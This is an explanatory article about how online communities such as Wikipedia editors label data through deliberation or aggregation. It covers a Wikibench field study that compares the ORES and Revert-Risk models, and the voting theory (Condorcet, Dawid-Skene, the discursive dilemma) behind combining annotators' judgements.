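# How communities deliberate over data labels and judge whether an AI system fits their norms

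## Labels, community norms and two ways to reach a group's answer

Community deliberation over data labels lets a group check an AI system against the group's own standards. Members judge a set of examples, discuss the ones they disagree on, and compare the system's behaviour with the answers they settle on. Much of the work has developed around online communities, such as Wikipedia's volunteer editors or the members of a Reddit forum, where software already helps decide which contributions stay up. The method can be used wherever people can judge a system's output case by case, including chatbot answers.

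### What labels are for

An item is a single thing that people judge, such as a comment, an edit to an article or a chatbot's answer. A label is the category or score that someone gives the item, and an annotator is the person who gives it. Many annotators are paid workers with no tie to the community whose comments they judge, though community members can also label items themselves. Developers increasingly let another AI model propose the labels and ask people only to check them. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) document this shift in *The Consensus Trap*, which reviews 346 papers.

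Developers use labels both to train a model and to test it. In training, they adjust the model automatically until its outputs match the labels on a large number of items. Chatbot makers often use a longer process, reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. Annotators rank alternative answers, the developers combine the rankings, they use the result to build a second model that can score any answer, and they train the chatbot further to give answers that score well. In testing, developers run a model on labelled items that they kept out of its training and count how often its output matches the label. Labels used for testing are called "ground truth", which Munir and colleagues define as the labels that people assume to be correct.

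Crowd workers' labels may not match a community's norms. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a study of labelling by Wikipedia editors, points to datasets in which crowd workers marked harmless phrases in African American English as toxic. If a forum whose members write in that dialect tested a moderation tool on such data, flagging those phrases would raise the tool's score, and members would discover the false alarms only after the forum switched it on.

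Some newer models need fewer labels for training. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two that accept written rules and past decisions when they are used, so changing the rules doesn't necessarily require retraining. But the past decisions are labelled items, and Mazzoni and Failla also needed the labels in five existing datasets to measure the models' performance.

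### One comment, from rule to model

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 comments through the whole process from rule to model. They wrote a guideline that barred any comment with at least one of three features, including obscene language. One group of annotators, who never saw the guideline, answered yes or no for each feature, and the researchers counted the comment as a violation if any feature was present. Another group read the guideline and judged directly whether the comment broke it. Twenty people judged each comment in each condition.

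The two procedures are logically equivalent, since the guideline barred only the three features, but the share of annotators whose answers came out as "violation" differed by about ten percentage points for the average comment. Annotators who only looked for features tended to produce more violations. In a parallel test with pictures of food and a school meal policy, the gap was about twenty points. Telling the annotators who looked for features that the aim was to judge whether comments were respectful did not close the gap for comments. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give a commenter the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" could harm somebody. This is plausible, though they did not test it directly.

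The researchers found the same difference when they trained a small language model on each set of labels and tested both versions on new comments that people had judged against the guideline. The version trained on feature labels was less accurate and wrongly flagged more comments. Results on comments were noisy, but the question put to labellers seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. Switching to direct judgements of the rule raised accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and using a larger model raised it by 2.1%.

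People make judgements about norms at several points in this sequence. Whoever writes the guideline decides what the forum forbids. Each annotator decides whether a mild swear word is bad enough to count. Someone then decides how many of the twenty annotators must see a violation before the comment is labelled as one, and a low threshold makes the forum strict. By the time training begins, each comment has only a yes or no label, and these separate decisions can't be recovered from the labels.

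### Four things a label may record

The experiment separated a question of fact from a question about a rule. Annotators can also report what they like or what they think others would say.

| What the label records | A question that asks for it | What would show the label to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the item | Does this comment contain obscene language? | A closer look at the comment |
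| The annotator's own preference | Would you want to see this comment? | Only evidence that the annotator misreported the preference |
| A belief about what others in the group think | Would most members find this comment offensive? | A survey of the members |
| A judgement of what the group's norm requires | Does this comment break the forum's rules? | Reasons drawn from the rule and from how the group understands it |

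Facts in this sense may not be clear-cut, since people disagree about what is obscene. They are distinct because the answer depends only on the comment, not on what anyone wants done about it.

The wording of the question steers annotators towards one of these, but a vague question can be read in several ways. Coyne gives the example "Evaluate whether this output is offensive." One annotator may report a personal reaction while another guesses at the public's, and the dataset then mixes the two without recording which is which. Annotators asked "Which best fits company policy?" apply the company's rules, while those asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" estimate public opinion. Asking whether the system should be able to produce the output at all is closer to holding a vote.

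In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured how much instructions affect agreement between annotators. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups and gave everyone the same 200 Twitter posts. Annotators who were asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" scored 0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Those who were asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and given detailed guidelines scored 0.78. The third group was asked the same question about criteria but given only a short definition, and scored 0.15. Asking about criteria therefore did not raise agreement by itself, apparently because annotators without a detailed standard fell back on their own feelings.

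The agreement score of 0.78 means that the annotators applied the guidelines similarly. No agreement score can show whether the members of a particular forum would accept those guidelines.

Researchers sometimes collect beliefs about other people on purpose. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) describes a task in which people labelling images also considered how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond. People can agree in such beliefs and still be wrong. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues had American Democrats, Republicans and independents label YouTube comments on political news, giving both their own reaction and the reaction they expected from the other camps. When two camps predicted what the third would find offensive, agreement was highest between Democrats and independents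 predicting for Republicans. Yet both predicted Republicans' answers poorly, so a panel without Republicans would have looked reliable despite being wrong about what they found offensive.

### Norms and preferences

A community norm is a standard that members of a group hold each other to, whether or not it is written down. It is distinct from what each member prefers. For example, a diner can want to leave a tray on the table and still know that people there return them. Researchers can ask about norms and preferences separately. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports an experiment about returning trays after a meal and not littering, in which participants estimated both how likely it was that the norm existed and what the person in the story was likely to want.

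Suppose a cycling forum forbids only insults and advertising. A member posts the tenth complaint of the month about helmet laws. Of a hundred members, eighty would rather not see it, but ninety-five agree that it breaks no rule. The forum would remove the post if it went by members' average preference, but its norm allows the post to stay. The same eighty members may benefit from that norm later, when they want to post something others would rather not see.

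Surveys have found this kind of gap, though its size varies. In the study by Weerasooriya and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to bar from social media only 23% of the general political comments their own group found offensive, and independents only 17%. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people to rate comments for toxicity and to say whether they personally wanted to see each one and whether it should be allowed online at all. The gap was smaller in this survey. In 70% of the cases where participants did not want to see a comment, they also thought nobody should be able to post it.

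Neither survey quite measures a community norm, because the participants shared no forum or rulebook and were giving their views on what a rule for the whole internet ought to be. To learn what a particular group's norm requires, someone has to ask people who know the norm and live under it.

### Aggregation, deliberation and the label distribution

Individual labels, which members give on their own judgement, will differ even when everyone answers the same question about the same norm. The group can reach a single answer by aggregation or deliberation, or it can keep the label distribution instead.

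Aggregation uses a formula to combine labels that people gave separately. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that the common formulas are a majority vote for yes-or-no questions and an average for ratings on a scale. If twelve of twenty members say that a comment breaks the rule, the majority label is "violation", and the members don't need to have discussed the comment with each other.

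Deliberation is an exchange of reasons about an item or a rule, in which people can change their minds. In the same case, one of the eight might point out that the comment quotes an insult in order to object to it, and some of the twelve might switch. The twelve might instead persuade the eight, or nobody might change their mind. The label the group settles on after discussion is the consensus label, which Kuo and colleagues call the "primary label".

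A label distribution is the full spread of individual labels, here 60% "violation" and 40% "no violation". Developers can train a model on those proportions or test it against them. Perspectivism is the view that differing labels can each be valid and that the data should keep that spread. A group can also combine the options by discussing an item, voting on whatever remains in dispute, and recording who dissented.

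### Why records of past behaviour are not enough

All of this takes people's time, and communities already produce large amounts of trace data, the records of what their members and moderators have done. Researchers often use these records in place of labels. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a dataset of 70,000 comments from seven Reddit forums, where each comment is labeled by whether moderators removed it.

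The first difficulty is that comments left up may still have violated a community's norms. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, studied the 97 most popular communities on Reddit and estimated that moderators removed one in twenty of the comments that violated widely accepted norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020. If a dataset included every comment and labeled those left up as "allowed", at least nine in ten of these violations would therefore get that label. Some communities may have tolerated some of these comments, since the study measured violations of eight norms common across Reddit, not of each community's own rules. The moderation record doesn't show whether a community tolerated a comment or its moderators never saw it.

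Removals are hardly cleaner as labels. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit forums, mainly political and controversial ones that publish their logs. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the entire conversation under review, whatever the individual comment said. About one case in seven drew conflicting decisions from different moderators, most often because a bot removed the comment and a human then restored it. In these cases, using the first decision as the label would mostly record the bot's settings. When two human moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had on average 51 more days of experience as a moderator, so the last decision may reflect seniority more than a view shared across the community.

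On Wikipedia, the corresponding record is the revert, in which an editor restores an earlier version of a page. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) looked at edits made through Tor, software that hides a user's network address. Editors reverted 41% of the Tor edits to articles, compared with 5.5% of edits from registered accounts. Part of the difference may be unrelated to quality, because Wikipedia has a policy of blocking Tor and an editor may revert a good edit for that reason alone. In 57% of cases, the reverting editor left no summary to explain the revert.

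Even a complete and accurate log is only a record of what people did, and the group needs to decide what they should do. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) represents how common a behaviour is separately from whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible, because how often people do something does not determine whether they may. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) asked about gossip about people who break norms, and answers about what people do differed from answers about what they should do. Kuo and colleagues argue that any test that treats past decisions as correct also repeats their errors and biases. If a forum's moderators have gone easy on their friends for years, the log will reflect that, and the members may want an AI system precisely to end it.

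## A complete case: Wikipedia editors label edits and compare two AI models

Wikibench is a tool that lets Wikipedia editors build a labelled dataset together and use it to test the AI models that help them find bad edits. Kuo and colleagues tried it on English Wikipedia in 2023 and describe it as the first system to help a community curate AI datasets.

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, so volunteers called patrollers check recent changes for edits to undo. Kuo and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing the 290,000 daily edits across all languages would take 483 hours of work a day, and that a model that flags likely damage cuts this by 90%. That model is part of ORES, a service that hosts AI models for many language editions, and it gives each edit a probability of being damaging. A second model estimates whether the editor acted in good faith, because some damage is accidental,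 such as when a newcomer breaks a table while trying to fix it.

### Wikilabels: one editor for each edit

ORES's developers got their labels from Wikilabels, a website separate from Wikipedia. Volunteers joined a labelling campaign there, took a batch of past edits, and marked each one as damaging or not and as good or bad faith. Only one person labelled each edit, without seeing anyone else's labels. The site had nowhere to discuss difficult cases, although every Wikipedia article has a talk page for that purpose. A label might therefore reflect the community's standards or only the labeller's own, and the data don't show which.

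Slips were also easy to miss. In 2017 a developer searched a file of about 20,000 labelled edits and found 203 marked as both "not damaging" and "bad faith", according to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public site where Wikipedia's developers track their work. A vandal's edit can turn out to be harmless, so the combination is possible, although the developer called it impossible. But some volunteers may have pressed the wrong button, since the developers also replaced the form's yes/no buttons with ones that spelled out the answers.

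Before designing a replacement for Wikilabels, Kuo and colleagues consulted eight Wikipedians who had used, built or assessed the site's AI tools. A common complaint was that Wikilabels made people leave Wikipedia to repeat judgements they were already making as patrollers. One compared capturing judgements during normal work to "sticking a waterwheel in a river". They also wanted discussion, data that everyone could inspect, and a process that each language edition could adapt to its own rules. For example, one said that using more than ten categories is "almost a crime" on Dutch Wikipedia, while English Wikipedia is full of them.

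### How an edit gets its labels in Wikibench

A patroller checks an edit on a page that compares the article before and after the change. Wikibench adds a small panel to this page, where the patroller marks the edit as damaging or not and as made in good or bad faith. The patroller can flag either answer as low confidence and add a note. These are individual labels, which nobody else can change.

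The first person's answers also become the edit's provisional consensus label. Any editor can then change that label, no matter how many individual labels disagree with the change. Kuo and colleagues decided against a majority vote because Wikipedia has a principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion". Of several possible rules for reaching consensus, they chose the one editors already use to settle disputes over articles. One editor makes a bold change, another who objects reverses it, and the two discuss it.

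If a patroller's new label differs from the consensus label, Wikibench shows a message suggesting that they talk to the others. If it matches, they see only a brief confirmation and carry on. When someone changes the consensus label, Wikibench notifies everyone who has labelled the edit.

Each edit has a talk page and a page of its own that lists everyone's labels, notes and usernames. Another page covers the whole dataset. Editors can sort it to find edits with few labels or the most disagreement, and it has a talk page for general questions about the project. Participants used this last page for more than the researchers had expected.

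### One week, twelve editors

Kuo and colleagues recruited through a Wikipedia discussion board, Reddit and the chat service Discord, and also wrote to active patrollers directly. Twelve editors from nine countries took part, ten of whom patrolled daily. They had made between about 900 and 48,000 edits, and three had registered only that year. Each agreed to give at least ten labels and join at least three discussions a day for five days. The researchers offered $150 for the whole study, which some participants turned down because they saw the study as part of their volunteer work.

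The group labelled 757 edits. The consensus label was "damaging" for 61% of them and "bad faith" for 48%. All twelve editors gave more than the minimum of 50 labels, and half gave more than 150.

Of the edits added while everyone was active, 79% received labels from at least two people. Across the whole dataset, only 57% did, because participants dropped out after their exit interviews while others kept adding edits. The "consensus" label for roughly 325 edits was therefore in effect one person's opinion, much as in Wikilabels, although other editors could see it and object.

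The twelve volunteers are also a narrow group of Wikipedia editors. Most of them patrol every day, so their labels reflect how patrollers see damage. People whose edits patrollers tend to undo may see it differently, and the study did not set out to include them. One week of labelling with daily quotas and an offer of payment is also little evidence of whether editors would keep labelling for months, though the extra labels are a hopeful sign.

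Visible usernames may also have influenced the answers. An editor who opens an edit's page can see who chose which label before choosing one, and one participant worried that if the "big guys" leaned one way, "maybe the small guys will follow". Kuo and colleagues did not test how much difference this made. The openness also had benefits. One participant learned from another editor's note, which would have been just as useful without a username. The participant could not see why adding an image to an article about a Southeast Asian coffee counted as damaging until the note, from an editor in Singapore, explained that the company logo in the image made it a copyright violation.

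### Disagreement and confidence

Kuo and colleagues plotted every edit that had more than one label on a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis measures disagreement. They counted "damaging" as −1 and "not damaging" as 1 and took the standard deviation of an edit's labels, which is zero if everyone agrees and highest if they split evenly. The vertical axis is the percentage of labels that people flagged as low confidence. They did the same for good and bad faith. The chart's four corners suggest different kinds of case:

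| | Labellers mostly agree | Labellers are split |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly confident** | A clear case | Probably a real difference in perspective |
| **Often unsure** | An edge case on which people still lean the same way | Probably an ambiguous edit |

Most edits were clear cases, but participants were confidently split on some. One of these edits divided a link into two. Some participants called it damaging because it broke Wikipedia's style guidelines. Others replied that it made the text easier to read and that the guideline was not strictly mandatory. They all understood what the edit had done, so looking at it more closely would not have settled the disagreement.

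The edge cases showed that the design lacked a way for the group to mark its consensus label as low-confidence, although individual editors could say they were unsure. One participant wanted this option for cases where "even after discussion we're not 100% sure".

The chart is only a rough guide. For an edit with two labels, disagreement can only be zero or the maximum, so one person's mistake can move the edit from one side of the chart to the other. People may also disagree because they understand "damaging" differently, as happened with an edit that added links to an article that already had too many. One participant considered the edit damaging because the links made the section hard to read. Another agreed that the article was overlinked but wrote that this was "not really damaging the article".

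### Participants rewrite the rules

The dispute about links began when two participants gave opposite labels, and four more soon joined in. One of them started a discussion on the project's main talk page about what "damaging" meant in general. The researchers' definition didn't help much because it said only that the label indicates whether an edit damages the article.

The participants wrote a new definition of damage, under which labellers compare the article after the edit with the article before it, not with what a better editor might have done. An edit that makes the article neither better nor worse is "not damaging". False information counts as damage even if it is perfectly formatted, so labellers sometimes need to check facts outside the article. People could still disagree about the extra links under this definition, but they would be arguing about whether the article had become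 worse. The participants also rewrote the definition of intent, making good faith the default unless there is a concrete reason to suspect otherwise.

Midway through the week, several participants noticed that administrators had hidden some of the labelled edits from public view. One wondered whether to keep them in the dataset, labelled "damaging" or "bad faith". Others thought that anyone should be able to inspect the data used to train and test an AI system, and the group agreed to remove the hidden edits. A participant who was an administrator made the change. As a result, the dataset can't be used to check how a model handles edits that administrators thought bad enough to hide.

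The participants also worried about how others might use their work, since damaging and bad-faith edits were far more common in the dataset than on Wikipedia. They added a warning that the dataset was not a representative sample and might be unsuitable for many purposes. They also wrote that anyone who wanted to use it on Wikipedia outside the research project should first establish "a strong consensus". Only twelve people had reached agreement, and they were careful not to present it as Wikipedia's.

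### Five other editors check the labels

Kuo and colleagues tested whether Wikibench's consensus labels matched what other editors would decide, starting with 90 edits that already had labels from Wikilabels. They deliberately included many difficult ones. The original labeller had been unsure about 30 of the 90. For another 30, the label conflicted with what had happened on Wikipedia, for example because the labeller had marked the edit as damaging but nobody had reverted it. The last 30 fell into neither group. The twelve participants labelled all 90 edits during their introductory sessions without being told that a check would follow, and then treated them like the rest of the dataset.

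Wikibench and Wikilabels had different labels for 33 of the 90 edits. They differed on damage for 27 edits and on intent for 18, including 12 where they differed on both. Five editors who had not taken part in the field study then labelled the 33 edits using an ordinary wiki page and its talk page, without knowing the earlier labels. Their consensus tended to match Wikibench's labels rather than Wikilabels'.

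This is modest evidence for Wikibench. Each question had two possible answers and the tools disagreed, so the five editors were breaking ties. They had all signed up for the field study or expressed interest in it, and they followed the same style of consensus-building as the first group, so a similar result is not surprising. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from discussion, because at least two people had labelled each of these edits in Wikibench, compared with one in Wikilabels, and having more people might have helped. Separating the two explanations would require a third set of labels, in which several editors judge each edit without discussing it.

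The 33 mismatches also don't mean that Wikilabels is wrong a third of the time, because unsure and conflicting labels made up two thirds of the sample but only about a quarter of the edits from which the researchers drew it.

### ORES against Revert-Risk

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, has developed a newer model called Revert-Risk to replace ORES's models. Instead of labels, its developers trained it on trace data that shows which past edits other editors had reverted. It predicts the probability that someone will revert a new edit.

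Kuo and colleagues compared the two models' scores with the consensus labels for damage using AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen damaging edit a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model that guesses at random would get 0.5, and one that always ranks the damaging edit higher would get 1. ORES got 0.84 and Revert-Risk got 0.79, so ORES would rank about five more of every hundred such pairs correctly.

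Revert-Risk's developers had reached the opposite conclusion. Wikimedia's *ORES* page says that Revert-Risk outperforms ORES "in almost all scenarios" if ORES's damage scores are treated as predictions of reverts. The page justifies treating them this way by saying that damaging edits must be reverted. But editors also revert edits that aren't damaging, and a model can raise its score on this test by predicting those reverts too.

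In one edit in the dataset, an editor removed vandalism that the vandal kept putting back. The participants labelled the removal as not damaging, and ORES classified it the same way. Revert-Risk predicted that somebody would revert it, and the vandal did. A test on past reverts would count that prediction as correct, but a patroller who relied on it to find vandalism could end up undoing the repair. Kuo and colleagues found more generally that Revert-Risk was more likely to flag harmless edits, probably because its training data included reverts unrelated to damage.

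The gap between 0.84 and 0.79 is probably not due to chance. With 757 edits, the usual formula gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.015. The large share of damaging edits doesn't by itself distort the comparison, because AUC doesn't depend on how common they are.

The choice of edits in the dataset could matter more. The 90 edits from Wikilabels may have been among those used to train ORES, which would give it a small advantage. Many others came from the participants' normal patrolling, and patrollers can use ORES to filter recent changes. Any who did so would have skipped damaging edits that ORES missed, which would raise its score, but also harmless edits that it correctly rated as safe, which would lower it. Aaron Halfaker, one of Wikibench's creators, also co-wrote the 2020 paper about ORES, so it would be good for an independent group to repeat the comparison.

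### Which models Wikipedia uses now

In September 2023, Halfaker wrote on the Wikimedia developers' public mailing list that Revert-Risk performed significantly worse than the older models for patrolling English Wikipedia, and asked whether the community had discussed the change. Luca Toscano of the machine-learning team replied that people who had switched their tools to Revert-Risk were very happy with it. The older approach required separate models for each language edition, most of which the team had never retrained, and keeping several hundred of them up to date was too much for a small group of engineers. A colleague who signed as Chris added that, even after years of work, the older models covered only about 33 of some 330 wikis.

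The two sides were largely answering different questions. Halfaker's results concerned English Wikipedia, where patrollers could choose between the models. On the roughly 300 wikis that ORES never covered, the alternative to Revert-Risk was having no model, and the Wikibench study can't show whether that would be better.

Replacing two scores with one also loses information. Wikimedia's developers argue that a single score is enough because ORES's scores for damage and good faith almost mirror each other. In the Wikibench dataset, however, 61% of edits were damaging and only 48% were in bad faith, so at least 13%, or about 100 edits, were damaging but made in good faith. A patroller might want to answer these with a friendly explanation instead of a warning, but a single score for the chance of a revert doesn't show which edits these are.

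Wikipedia now uses both kinds of model. Wikimedia is retiring the ORES service but still runs the ORES models on a newer platform. The developers no longer retrain these models or add languages, but they have promised to consult the community before removing them. They have been adding Revert-Risk filters to wikis that lack the ORES models. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* lists an open proposal to extend the filters to nearly all wikis, including the busiest.

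Revert-Risk also powers Automoderator, a program that reverts edits without waiting for a person. A November 2025 notice on Wikimedia Phabricator offered communities a choice between the existing model and a multilingual version, which the developers expected to catch more bad edits with fewer false alarms. Unless developers filter automatic reverts out of the trace data, a future model could learn from Automoderator's mistakes as if they were decisions by human editors.

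### Later systems

Several projects have since extended the idea. *ORES-Inspect* helps Wikipedians audit ORES by directing them to edits where ORES's prediction conflicts with what editors later did. Auditors then label those edits themselves, so a revert is treated as a sign of a possible error rather than as the correct label. Kuo later led PolicyCraft, which helps communities write policies by discussing specific cases, and worked on a project with Dutch Wikipedia about developing an AI model and its labels together.

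Some later work goes beyond moderation. *Botender* (2025) presents a system for communities to design AI agents together, again using specific cases. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a test for healthcare chatbots in which community members help collect the data and work with experts to decide what to evaluate.

Community members can also have preferences that fact-checking would not reveal. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), blind participants helped set the criteria for AI-generated pictures of braille notetakers, portable devices for reading and writing. Real notetakers commonly have either a standard keyboard or a braille one, so a picture of either would be accurate. The participants consistently preferred the braille keyboard because it made tactile culture more prominent and fitted their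 campaign for public investment in accessible technology.

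## Choosing between counting judgements and discussing them

Wikipedia's editors distrust polls, so in Wikibench they decide each consensus label by discussion. Most dataset builders count labels instead, and they have a good mathematical argument for it.

### Why a majority can beat its members

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem, which concerns a group voting on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. It assumes that all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right and that their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If so, the majority in a group of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

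Suppose five annotators independently judge whether a comment contains a threat, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are. The chance that three particular annotators are right and the other two wrong is 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 0.035. There are ten ways to choose the three, so the chance that exactly three are right is 0.346. The chance is 0.259 for exactly four and 0.078 for all five. These add up to 0.683, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. With 25 such annotators, it would be right about 85% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

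By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member's judgement when each member does worse than chance. If each of the five is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, and adding people lowers that further. Few annotators do that badly overall, but they can on particular kinds of item. For example, outsiders may mistake friendly insults between a forum's regulars for abuse, and the majority label from a hundred outsiders would then be more likely to be wrong than one outsider's label.

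Annotators also differ in skill, which a simple majority vote ignores. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each person's reliability without an answer key. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority labels. It then estimates how often each annotator says "violation" when the provisional answer is "violation" and when it is "no violation". It uses these rates to calculate a new probability for each answer, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. If someone calls nearly everything a violation, their "violation" labels count for little, but a rare "no violation" from them can count for a lot.

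If two labels are equally likely in advance and each annotator is equally accurate on both, the best weight for an annotator's vote is the natural logarithm of their odds of being right. That is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time. One 90% annotator should therefore outweigh five 60% annotators who all choose the other label, but not six.

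Annotators' accuracies are unknown in practice, so Dawid and Skene's method infers them from which annotators agree with each other. If four outsiders and one speaker of a dialect label comments written in it, the speaker will often disagree with the other four and may well get the lowest weight. Fleisig and colleagues trace this kind of mistake to two meanings of "bias". A label far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but the annotator who gave it may understand the comment better than the rest did, and the average may reflect the others' prejudice.

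### Errors that annotators share

Independence is probably the premise that fails most often. Suppose that a fifth of a forum's difficult comments quote an insult to object to it, and that each annotator judges 20% of these correctly and about 70% of the rest. Everyone's overall accuracy is still 60%, and five annotators still reach a correct majority about 68% of the time. But the majority of 101 annotators would be right about nearly all the other comments and wrong about nearly all the quotations, so it would be right 80% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if their errors were independent. Adding more annotators would not raise this further.

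In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, the annotators who only looked for features leaned towards "violation", which was a shared error of this sort. Using more annotators would have measured that lean more precisely without removing it.

### What makes a label about a norm right

The theorem also applies only if the question has a correct answer. It is easy to check whether a comment contains a link, but less obvious what would make the judgement "this breaks our rule" correct.

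Saying that a comment breaks the rule could mean that most members would say it does. If 60% of a forum's members think a comment breaks the rule, then five members chosen at random will produce a majority for "violation" about 68% of the time. The calculation is the same as before, but the remaining 32% is now sampling error, the chance that the five members' majority differs from that of the whole membership. Under this definition, the majority view of the whole membership is always correct.

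Or it could mean that the rule, as the group understands it, supports that answer better than the alternative. Then even a large majority can be mistaken, for example because most members have forgotten an exception they adopted last year. The theorem still applies if members are right more often than not, but counting more votes can't establish whether they are, so somebody has to look at the reasons.

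Fleisig and colleagues add that some items have no single correct label, because reasonable people can fully understand the task and still disagree. The Wikipedia editors who disagreed over dividing a link in two may be an example. A vote might be a fair way to choose a label for that edit, but it wouldn't be evidence that the losing side had made a mistake.

### When majorities contradict each other

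Counting can also go wrong when every annotator is careful and consistent. Suppose a forum removes a comment if it targets a person and is hostile, and only then. Three annotators judge one comment:

| | Does it target a person? | Is it hostile? | Should it be removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

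Most of the three people think the comment targets a person and most think it is hostile, so under the rule it should be removed. But most also think it should stay. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A developer who asked them about the two conditions and applied the rule to the majority's answers would label the comment "remove", while one who asked them for a verdict would label it "keep".

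Voting on each condition typically misses less abuse than voting on removal, but wrongly removes more comments. Suppose again that five annotators each have an independent 60% chance of judging each condition correctly. If a comment meets both conditions, voting on the conditions removes it 47% of the time, while voting on removal does so only 25% of the time. If it meets just one, voting on the conditions wrongly removes it 22% of the time, compared with 9% for voting on removal. A forum that worries most about missed abuse therefore has some reason to vote on the conditions, while one that worries most about wrongful removals has some reason to vote on removal.

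Christian List and Philip Pettit, who work on the philosophy of group decisions, proved in 2002 that no cleverer formula gets rid of the problem. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two claims and whether both hold together, as in the forum's rule. It shows that no formula can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the formula works for every combination of individual judgements, as long as each person answers every question consistently.
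- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which judgement.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on the individual answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
- Collective rationality: the group answers every question, its answers are consistent, and it accepts what follows from them.

Ana, Ben and Chloe's judgements are enough to prove the result for a group of three. Exactly two of them accept each of three claims: that the comment targets a person, that it is hostile and that it should stay. Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat these claims alike. If the group accepts all three, it keeps a comment that it should remove under its own rule, and if it rejects all three, it removes a comment that it judges to meet neither condition.

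Every way to avoid the contradiction gives something up. If the group votes on the conditions and derives the verdict from them, it gives up systematicity, because nobody's opinion about removal counts directly. If it gives a moderator the final say, it gives up anonymity. The group could also accept a claim only if more than two thirds of its members do, which is enough to prevent contradictions with these questions. But then Ana, Ben and Chloe would have no group judgement, because every majority in the table is exactly two thirds.

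Discussion resolves the contradiction only if it changes the pattern of judgements, as it would if Ben persuaded Ana and Chloe that the comment isn't hostile. But the three of them may come to understand each other perfectly and still keep their original judgements, in which case any formula they then use has to combine the same judgements as before. Discussion may even lead them into the dilemma. If they settle the conditions one at a time, they will agree by majority that the comment targets a person, then that it is hostile, and find that they have committed themselves to a removal that two of them oppose.

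People who discuss their labels together would at least notice that their votes conflict, and could rethink what "hostile" means, change the rule or decide which vote should prevail in future. Annotators who submit separate labels and leave don't have that opportunity.

### The reasons a vote leaves out

Ben and Chloe disagree about both conditions, but they both want to keep the comment, so a count of verdicts records them as agreeing. If someone then posts equally harsh words that clearly target a person, Chloe should, by her own reasoning, vote to remove the new comment, and Ben, by his, should vote to keep it. A developer couldn't predict this split from their earlier votes alone.

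Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Full-Stack Alignment*, objecting to the common practice of representing what people value as a ranking of options. A ranking omits the reasons behind it, so it doesn't show whether a person puts work before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, or whether a preference reflects a considered choice or an addiction.

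Counting judgements without recording the reasons behind them matters most when a community disagrees. One side may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while the other wants to limit harmful speech to protect dignity and safety. People can examine these arguments and sometimes reconcile them. Edelman and colleagues argue that once the data contain only two opposite rankings, the dispute looks like a difference in taste.

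They also find it inadequate to write values down as ordinary text, as developers do when they give a model a list of principles. Text can contain reasons or slogans, and the model has to infer which is which. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that would separate lasting values from passing wants, represent shared norms, and include the justifications an AI system needs to handle new cases. For example, an assistant helping someone with their health might infer that the person wants "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life.

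The argument is stronger against data on clicks and purchases than against labels. An annotator who answers "Does this break the rule?" has at least been asked to set personal wants aside, although the label still doesn't include a reason. The argument also doesn't quite support discussion, since annotators could write down their reasons without meeting. The alternative is at an early stage, and Edelman and colleagues themselves list "still mostly theoretical" and a shortage of implementations among its problems.

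*OpenAI x DFT* reports on a related practical trial, funded by OpenAI, with 500 people sampled to represent the US population. The trial covered divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who wants advice about abortion. The organisers compiled the values that emerged as wisest into a "moral graph", which developers could use to train a model.

### What counting protects

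Discussing a comment takes much more working time than labelling it separately. If five annotators each spend thirty seconds on a comment, they use two and a half minutes in total. A ten-minute discussion among the same five uses fifty minutes, enough for all of them to label twenty comments separately. Discussing every item is therefore impractical for a dataset of tens of thousands.

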